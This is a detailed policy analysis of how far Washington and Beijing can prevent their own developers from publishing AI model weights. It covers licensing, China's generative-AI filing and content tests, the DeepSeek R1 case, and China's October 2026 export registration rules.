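# How far Washington and Beijing can stop their own AI developers from releasing model weights

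## What it takes for a government to stop a weight release

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output for any input. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if its training data and code stay private. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface without receiving the weights. The same model can be offered both ways. Amazon sells access to its Ergo model through its own cloud, and customers can also download the weights from Hugging Face, a New York-based platform for sharing AI models, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

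Companies in China and the United States publish most of the strongest open-weight models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, describes why a government might want to stop them. A capable enough model could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, or automate attacks on computer systems. The report also lists benefits that a ban would take away. Open weights let small firms and academics build on models they could not afford to train, and let hospitals and banks use AI without sending their data to anyone. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but did not rule them out for later models.

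### How a release works, and why nobody can undo it

A developer releases a model by uploading the weight files to a platform such as Hugging Face and attaching a licence. It may offer a hosted version first. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). After that, cloud companies could offer the model on their own machines, and other developers could adapt it and post their versions.

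In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) divides licences into permissive ones, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let people modify, sell and redistribute the model, and custom ones, which add conditions. Kimi K3's licence, for instance, requires larger companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Some licences also require users to display the model's name on their products, but almost nobody complies (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). Courts have tested few of these terms. Even an enforceable licence is only a contract, so a developer can sue a user who breaks it but cannot retrieve the weights that way.

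The developer cannot recall released weights by other means either. NTIA pointed out that even if a platform deletes its copy, everyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server that anyone could order to stop. The developer also cannot repair a released model remotely. Users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data) and then share the altered version.

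A model's size makes some difference to how well a government can restrict it after release. NTIA observed that large, heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands have more effect. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model at a useful speed takes far more expensive equipment. A government that acts after release can therefore still make a very large model harder to use commercially. It cannot get rid of the copies, so NTIA judged that restrictions work best before a capability first appears in any open-weight model.

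### The steps of an effective stop

A government that wants to prevent a release has to do four things:

1. learn of the release in advance;
2. have some means, legal or informal, to forbid it;
3. reach every developer able to make it;
4. keep the ban in force against courts, lobbying and evasion.

How much warning a government gets depends largely on the developer. Moonshot gave some public notice of its K3 release. Four days before the weights came out, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company planned to publish them by 27 July. Amazon introduced Ergo on 1 December and released the weights the same day, without public warning (Amazon, 2026). Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host on *Podcast #21* (2026), said that no one had expected it, especially after Amazon had cut its main AI research team in July. Officials may have known in advance, but they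 would have needed a source of information such as a filing rule, a testing agreement or a contact inside the company. In 2024 NTIA said that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open-weight models and respond to them.

NTIA listed several ways a government could restrict a release: outright prohibitions, export controls, licences that a developer must obtain before publishing, staged releases that widen access step by step, and orders to platforms not to carry certain weights. In the United States, each of these would have to overcome the argument, made to the agency by several commenters, that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights as some courts have held it protects open-source software. Export controls also generally do not cover technology that is already public. Officials can also ask a company not to release weights without using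 any law, and a company that depends on the government for contracts, permits or goodwill may well agree.

The more developers a government has to restrain, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including start-ups, a non-profit institute and large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. If each of twelve developers independently had a 95 per cent chance of complying with a ban, the chance that all twelve complied would be about 54 per cent (0.95¹²). Independence is a pessimistic assumption where one ministry warning reaches every company at once. But the list of developers keeps changing. Meinhardt and colleagues did not name the phone maker Xiaomi among their examples in December 2025. By 20 October 2026 a Xiaomi model led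 one independent ranking of open models, as Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, and two weeks later Moonshot published a stronger one.

No government can control every developer in the world. NTIA warned that if other countries with capable developers impose no limits, the risks will persist whatever Washington does, and that a strict rule may push investment and talent towards countries without one.

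A ban also has to survive lobbying and lawsuits. When the Trump administration was reported this summer to be considering measures against Chinese open models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, as Sharma recounts. Companies can also sue, and if a court suspends a ban for even one afternoon, the developer has time to release the weights. The government may win the appeal, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

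Microsoft's experience with one of its own models in April 2024 shows that when one step fails, the others are of little use. Researchers at the company's Asian laboratory, working in China, published a language model called WizardLM 2. Company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a press report relayed by Slashdot, and the team said it had "accidentally missed" the safety testing. Microsoft took the model down within hours, but by then, 404 Media reported, several people had downloaded it and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face. They probably broke no rule, since two of the model's three versions carried the Apache licence. Microsoft employed the researchers, had a rule and wanted it kept. That gave it more power over this release than any government is likely to have over a private company's, but it did not know in time to stop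 it.

### Authority, reach and will

People arguing over open weights tend to conflate a government's legal authority, practical reach and political will to stop a release. A government has legal authority if it may forbid the release under rules that its courts would uphold. It has practical reach if it can find out about the release and make the developer obey, with or without a law. It has political will if it wants the release stopped despite the loss of business, influence and research. Restraining its own developers is a different power from blocking foreign weights at the border. China bans Hugging Face at home, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* mentioned, but Chinese companies publish their weights on the site.

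A release that goes ahead does not by itself show which of the three requirements was missing. Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December may have gone ahead because no US law allowed officials to stop it, because they heard too late to use such a law, or because they were glad to see a strong American open model.

Official statements reveal a little about whether a government wants to stop a release. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) praised the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, about three weeks after the weights came out. The Communist Party owns the newspaper, so the article is fair evidence that the leadership did not mind the release. It is not evidence of whether Beijing could have prevented it, since a party newspaper might have printed much the same praise if officials had tried and failed. Meinhardt and colleagues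 found that the Chinese government had played a substantial part in the rise of the country's open models, but saw no guarantee that its support would continue. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Sharma describes the measures under discussion that summer as aimed at Chinese models, so the decision reveals little about how Washington would treat an American developer.

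The absence of a release is just as hard to interpret. Baidu needed no government order to keep its best models private for years, because its chief executive thought that was the better business. It then published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under pressure from competitors. The informative cases are those in which a government is known to have tried to stop a release and the developer's response is on record.

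### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

In early December 2026 the field includes these developers, with a prominent recent open-weight model from each:

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights public (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | August |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | October |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | by 20 October |
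| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1 December |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | November |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | October |
| Reflection AI | United States | Beam | October |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3.5 Super | by 20 October |

Alibaba also belongs on any such list, since other developers have built more variants on its models than on Google's and Meta's combined, according to a report that Xinhua cites. The American entries in the table are very new. Lambert wrote in mid-October that without the Meta and Reflection models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

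*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail proprietary ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. An open model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag grows each day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released. Earlier flagship open models had similar lags at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3.

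Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure may better reflect the gap on work that matters. Amazon's own results show a similar pattern. On its private set of very long tasks, Ergo solved 20.5 per cent and Fable 5.2 solved 72.6 per cent, a far wider gap than on most of the public coding tests Amazon reported.

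Raschka's scores also give a rough idea of what a ban by one country alone would have achieved. If Washington had stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, anyone could still have downloaded a higher-scoring model from Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Beijing had stopped K3.1 Pro and every other Chinese model that scores above Ergo, Ergo would have been the best open model in early December, and the open frontier would have been 84 days further back. However, the ranking of Ergo and Kimi depends on the test. On Amazon's private software-engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4 per cent and Kimi 58.6.

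The "policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its arrival in an open one. A government that waits until a dangerous ability appears in a public hosted model has that long to decide on a ban and impose it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would have been 64 days. Laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so officials who test models before launch could start sooner.

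## China's algorithm filing and content review, tested on DeepSeek's R1

Chinese officials already test chatbots before the public can use them. The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing from any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Seven departments issued the measures that July, and they took effect in August. Press reports often describe the result as state approval of models. For example, Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth* refers to language models that the government had "approved for commercial release".

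Whether developers also need approval to publish weights depends on what the rules count as a service. R1 is a good test case. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released its weights on 20 January 2025, and the model alarmed investors so much that Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A Chinese chatbot company usually goes through two filings with similar names. The older and lighter one is the algorithm filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, introduced it with three other agencies in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank videos in an app. The provider enters its name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment in an online system. It can file up to ten working days after the service starts, so the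 agencies are very unlikely to have intended the filing as a permit.

*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) cites the registry's user manual to show that companies must also list their training data sets. The filing does not appear to give the state access to the algorithms or the code, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. A regulator can learn from the filing that a model exists and what data went into it, but does not receive the weights.

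The content review is much harder. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, found that the CAC had built a separate procedure for generative AI alongside the old one. The Interim Measures give little sign of it, since they largely repeat the 2022 requirements. One lawyer explained, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

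The steps are now on paper in at least one city. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets them out roughly as follows:

1. The company reports to the provincial CAC office and collects a form.
2. It assesses its own model and writes up the results, together with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
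3. It sets up test accounts for the officials, some with its extra moderation layer and some without.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company makes changes and submits again.
5. The national CAC repeats the review, then either issues a filing number or sends the company back to file afresh.

A company that only uses another developer's filed model through an API needs a local registration, not a security assessment report. By 28 February 2026, the CAC had counted 796 filed services and 481 registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracking service. Qian's *China's AI Landscape* found from more than 6,000 registry records that the review typically takes two to five months for companies that develop their own models.

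The CAC hardly ever refuses a model outright. The lawyers told Bit Wise that a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again, and that some may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45 per cent of the country's 305 models had been filed, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

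Companies that skip the review risk a shutdown. In the first half of 2024, officials in Chongqing summoned the operators of several unfiled sites, including one that offered ChatGPT, and ordered them to stop at once. The law firm Guantao recounts these cases in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a note on the legal risks of deploying DeepSeek.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who had observed that many firms merely register their assessments with the local CAC office. Matt Sheehan, co-author of the registry study, thought regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. For chatbots aimed at the general public, the evidence favours Sheehan's view, because officials can use the model before launch and the service is not allowed to open without a number they issue.

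Local governments pay companies to file. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, Qian found. Many cities also cite their number of models as a sign of innovation, so local officials have some reason to want applications to succeed.

### What the content tests measure

Two documents specify the tests in numbers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, was the current version when DeepSeek released R1. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025 from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main figures.

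| Test | Smallest allowed question bank | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers across all risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand, and 1,000 or more by software | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |

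The list has 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, pornography and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven infringe other people's rights, as defamation does. The last two, inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical advice. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others.

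A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain forbidden content. It can't pass by avoiding politics, because the questions it must answer include ones on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Of 300 sampled from these required questions, it may decline no more than 15.

These are also the company's own tests, run on its own questions. The questions officials ask when they log in to the test accounts are not public, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content would come first. The American translators of the 2025 standard doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

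The tests would do little to help a government set a release threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under the TC260 document's general provisions, providers should watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard has no such section. A question about nerve agents might come up under terrorism or national security, but the model would pass by refusing to answer, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

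Both documents apply the 90 per cent mark to the model's unfiltered output, which would explain why Guangzhou wants some test accounts without the moderation layer. A company therefore can't rely on a keyword filter and has to train the political limits into the weights. If it then publishes the same weights, users abroad download those limits too. Webster (2026) similarly observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" built in at release.

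### Is a weight file a service?

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology but have not offered such services there. Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related techniques, and a provider as anyone who uses that technology to provide a service, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means".

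A company that uploads weights to a foreign site can argue that it is not providing a service. A weight file generates nothing until somebody loads it onto a computer, and the definitions distinguish the model from the service that uses it. The company can also argue that it is not addressing the mainland public, since China blocks Hugging Face. Posting the file on a Chinese site as well would weaken only the second argument.

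The drafting history supports the company. According to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. The final text dropped "develops" and covered only those who provide services directly. A developer whose published weights end up in another company's chatbot is at most an indirect provider.

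A determined official could still find grounds to intervene. The research exclusion applies only to organisations that offer no services in China, so DeepSeek, which runs a public app there, cannot claim it. The phrase "other means" might also cover downloads.

That reading fits badly with the 2025 standard. When a model runs on users' own devices, the standard requires the provider to activate the service through official channels, screen the output against a keyword library and push security updates. A developer can't do any of this through a weight file alone. If publishing weights counted as providing a service, practically every Chinese open-weight release would break the standard. The standard's listed drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which all publish weights and are unlikely to have helped write a ban on doing so.

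The rules do apply to a model's weights once somebody in China builds a public service on them. Under the TC260 document, providers that used another company's foundation model had to choose one already filed with the authorities. An open-weight developer that wanted Chinese businesses to build public chatbots on its model therefore had a commercial reason to file it. But the duty to use a filed model fell on the business running the chatbot, and the 2025 standard does not repeat it. Guantao interprets the rules as requiring neither a filing nor a registration from a company that uses a model only in-house.

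Another rule applies at the research stage. JD Supra's *DeepSeek and China's AI Regulatory Landscape* lists developing models that can mobilise public opinion as a scientific activity that requires expert review. This review might bring a model to outsiders' attention early, but the rule does not require developers to have a filing number before they publish the finished weights.

### What applied to R1

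DeepSeek offered R1 through its app and programming interface, and as a 671-billion-parameter download under the MIT licence. On the narrower reading of Article 2, the rules in force in January 2025 treated these very differently:

| Requirement | App and interface for the Chinese public | Weights on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Applied | Did not apply |
| Content review and filing number | Applied | Did not apply |
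| Content tests | Applied | No separate test, but the app ran the same model |
| Company's own reassessment after an important update | Applied | Did not apply |
| Suspension as a penalty | Could close the service | Could not recall the file |

DeepSeek had filed by 31 March 2025, when the CAC's list of 346 services included it, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). It probably filed before R1's release, since Qian found that most leading developers had entered the system by late 2024. But the registry lists model families, not individual versions. R1 and its predecessor V3 share a single entry, "DeepSeek", so the registry does not show whether officials ever examined R1.

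The dates make a full review of R1 unlikely. A company has to submit a finished model, and the review usually takes at least two months, so DeepSeek would have had to submit R1 by about 20 November 2024. That was five weeks before it published V3, the model it built R1 on. DeepSeek more plausibly treated R1 as an update to a service it had already filed. The TC260 document left companies to reassess important updates themselves.

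No official review of the weights before the upload is publicly known. Meinhardt and colleagues record that DeepSeek published a technical report two days after the launch, and a 12-page safety report only with a later, peer-reviewed paper. They also found that the company had succeeded with little or no direct state support. Senior officials knew of the company, because Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a symposium after V3 attracted attention. They could have asked what DeepSeek would release next, but the invitation is not evidence that they did.

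### The amended Cybersecurity Law and the missing AI law

Lawmakers did not address open weights when they later amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, raise fines, extend the law's reach abroad and add Article 20 on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In the translation by Chambers, a legal publisher, the article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening "risk monitoring, assessment, and security supervision". It does not mention open-source models or weights, or require developers to ask permission before publishing them. The higher fines may still matter to chatbot companies, because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

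A general AI law could settle the matter, but China doesn't have one. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, according to a commentary by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan relayed by Geopolitechs. In March 2026 the national legislature was still promising research on such a law, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Two months later the State Council added faster work on "comprehensive AI legislation" to its agenda, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) summarised it.

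At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of rules for open-source releases. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed.

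Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help someone synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang (2026) collected these proposals in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* and think Beijing is moving towards such a system, though they acknowledged in August that it had not reached legislation. The export registration that began on 16 October is closer to Chen's middle tier than anything in the content rules.

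Chinese officials gave mixed signals about open releases in the summer of 2026. A national action plan announced at a conference in July includes promoting open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). At the same conference, Xi Jinping called for new laws and risk-monitoring systems, which Trivium China (2026), a research firm, took as a hint of stronger controls on open releases.

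### Do Chinese models need approval before release?

In practice, a chatbot or programming interface for the Chinese public must pass review before release. Published weights do not have to, at least under the rules in force before October 2026. DeepSeek's release dates are hard to reconcile with such a requirement. The company published V3 on 26 December 2024, R1 on 20 January 2025 and an improved V3 on 24 March. It made these three major releases in 88 days under one registry entry, when a single review usually took at least two months.

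Officials may have consented informally, which the registry would not show. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop a release "through legal or other means", and concludes that Beijing allowed recent models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot because it did not consider the risk unacceptable. That may be right, but it assumes that officials knew enough about each model in time to decide. The content rules do not guarantee that they will when a company updates a model it has already filed.

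The rules give the CAC leverage over developers. It can suspend an app or delay a new app's filing number, so a company with millions of Chinese users would think carefully before publishing weights against the regulator's wishes. The threat is weaker against a developer that earns most of its money abroad, because the registry does not cover overseas operations.

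## China's October 2026 export registration for model weights

Export law applies when technology leaves the country, so it can cover weight files that China's content review largely does not. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries extended export law to AI models through Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026).

The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November. The announcement also includes an order that took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export on the ministry's website. A developer about to publish a listed model therefore has to register now but does not yet need a licence.

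### The export catalogue and TikTok

The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. *AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies going abroad, distinguishes the catalogue from the Export Control Law, which covers goods and technology with military uses. Technology outside the catalogue can be exported freely. Exporters have to register their contracts for it, but an unregistered contract is still valid.

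One earlier revision gave Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's US business. Two weeks later the ministries restricted the export of "personalised information push" technology based on data analysis, a description that fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance promised to comply. From then on, a buyer who wanted the algorithm needed Beijing's consent as well as Washington's. When the two governments agreed on the outline of a deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of the technology under Chinese law.

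Beijing gained this influence without ever publicly refusing a licence. But its task was easier with TikTok than it would be with open weights, because ByteDance held the algorithm on its own servers and negotiated with a few known buyers over several years, which gave officials plenty of time to step in.

### Which models the draft would restrict

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine Southern Window, lists the draft's tests for the core technology of large models. A model has to meet only one of them to count as restricted:

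- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities are at a leading global level, meaning in the top ten.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent over the line, and was the largest open model in the world when it came out in July, according to People's Daily Online. Its size alone would make it restricted, whatever its training compute or rank. Rong applied the tests to other Chinese models too:

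| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes, for the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes |

The draft excludes technology that is already public, so of these four only ERNIE 5.0 would be fully subject to the new controls.

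The compute test would cover fewer models than the size test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model that used all of its 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 6 trillion tokens. But most large models now use only a small share of their parameters for each token. One that used 50 billion per token would have to train on about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

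The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Neither Rong nor the official media's account of the thresholds specifies which ranking to use, and different benchmarks put models in different orders. A developer also has to register before outsiders have tested the model, so it must guess where the model will rank. For officials, though, a top-ten cutoff has an advantage over a fixed number because it rises as models improve and also catches small models that perform unusually well.

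Other tests depend on training data. A model trained on China's "important data" and then used to provide services would be restricted, and one trained on its "core data" would be banned from export. Core data bear on national security, the main sectors of the economy or major public interests, and important data are a broader category below them. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that these limits apply to models of any size. They would probably have little effect on a developer that trained only on public web pages.

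Published accounts of the draft describe three outright bans on AI exports:

- models that provide services after training on core data;
- high-performance agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, if their sole or main use is in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work;
- technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and vary it.

An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) summarized this as a ban on "core large models" and a restriction on "important" ones. These categories depend on the kind of data a model was trained on, not on how well it performs.

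The ban on malicious-code technology is the one most likely to affect an ordinary open release, because any strong coding model can write some malware, even if it wasn't built for hacking. If officials decided that the ban covered a general model, its developer could not get a licence at all. The draft also restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, which good coding models also do.

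Agent technology has separate numerical tests. One covers systems that can split a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of those steps. Another covers systems that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy and combine three or more of them at the same success rate. Rong expects these tests to affect the agent products of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies move them abroad. A developer could therefore publish a model that is too small to be restricted and still have to register the agent software that comes with it.

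### One release through the registration system

Suppose Moonshot trained a new model the size of Kimi K3 and wanted to give its weights to everyone. Under the rules in force since October, it would have to do the following:

1. Decide whether the model is on the draft list. Companies make this judgement themselves, according to the commerce ministry's spokesperson, who answered questions about the announcement on the day it came out. At 2.8 trillion parameters, the model is on the list.
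2. Check whether the release is a kind of export that needs registration. The kinds are transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, passing control of its owner to a foreign party, and anything else the ministry specifies. An open licence allows use abroad, so the release qualifies.
3. Fill in the ministry's online form. It asks mainly for details of the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal.
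4. Upload the weights.

Moonshot could not avoid registering just by posting the file on a Chinese website, because the same licence would still allow people abroad to use it. A model trained abroad may not need to be registered. The spokesperson said the decisive question is whether restricted technology moves out of China, and weights produced by a foreign subsidiary in a foreign data centre might not involve such a transfer.

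The form suits a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient or destination and a price of zero. The form's main items also leave out the weights and any safety test results. Officials would learn that a large model was about to come out and what its developer said it was for, but they would have to ask for more information to find out whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

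The announcement sets no waiting period and requires no approval. It also gives officials no grounds for refusing a registration and specifies no penalty for failing to register. On paper, then, Moonshot could register and publish on the same day. The ministry could still phone the company before it publishes, or use a stronger power. Since 2004, the Foreign Trade Law has let the ministry temporarily ban the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue, if the State Council approves. The registration duty seems to rest on a revised version of the same provision, since the spokesperson cited Articles 18 and 20 of the law and said the ministry had obtained approval.

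### The promised automatic licence

Once the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of restricted technology will need a licence. Under the ordinary procedure in the State Council's rules on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application, then another 15 to examine the signed contract. The process could take nine weeks in total, a delay that would have roughly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the best proprietary models.

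The ministry has promised to spare open releases this wait. The spokesperson said that exporters of AI technology that a company makes open source would get "automatic licences and other facilitation measures", so that they could "basically" export it as soon as they declared it. The same treatment would apply to several other activities, including computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad for their own use and joint research with foreign resources.

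Officials may have little room to refuse an automatic licence. In China's trade in goods, the ministry uses automatic licences to monitor imports and exports, and must grant one to any trader who applies properly. If the term means the same for technology, the ministry could not refuse to license an open release while the promise stood. But it has not published detailed rules for AI, and the word "basically" leaves room for exceptions. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies are now asking for clearer operating instructions.

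How strictly the draft would treat a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app, website or online software | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
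| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | No control |

The registration requirement is almost the reverse of the content rules, which cover the chatbot but not the model weights. ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes letting foreigners use a service from handing them the technology behind it. A company that keeps its best model on Chinese servers can sell access to it worldwide without asking the commerce ministry.

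The draft excludes technology that "has already entered the public domain" through open-source release or academic papers, much as US export rules exempt published information. Because of the word "already", a developer cannot rely on this exclusion for a release it has yet to make, as the last row of the table shows. Once the weights are out, they are no longer controlled technology, so officials can use the export rules against a given model only before its release.

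The exemptions also make it easier to publish a model's weights than to supply them to one foreign customer. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model at a single foreign hospital, but only an automatic licence to release the weights to everyone, including criminals. The rules make more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from buying exclusive access to Chinese technology than as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

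### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer listed in Hong Kong, had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement. Yuyuan Tantian reported that evening that both had registered smoothly and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The account represents a state broadcaster, and its report was meant to calm companies and foreign observers, so the report alone would be weak evidence.

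MiniMax confirmed its part the next day in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange, where companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. In the statement, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026), the company said it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of "several" models, some recently published and some still to come. Officials therefore heard about at least one MiniMax model before the public could download it. The statement also suggests that a company can register a batch of models in advance, which would make the requirement less burdensome and give the ministry a rough schedule of releases.

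It is less clear what DeepSeek registered. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) carried a report that does not name a model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is a plausible candidate because its name appears to include the date 17 October, the day after the registration requirement took effect. The registration may also have covered DeepInfer, the company's software for running models, which it published on 20 October. In either case, DeepSeek completed registration in less than a week.

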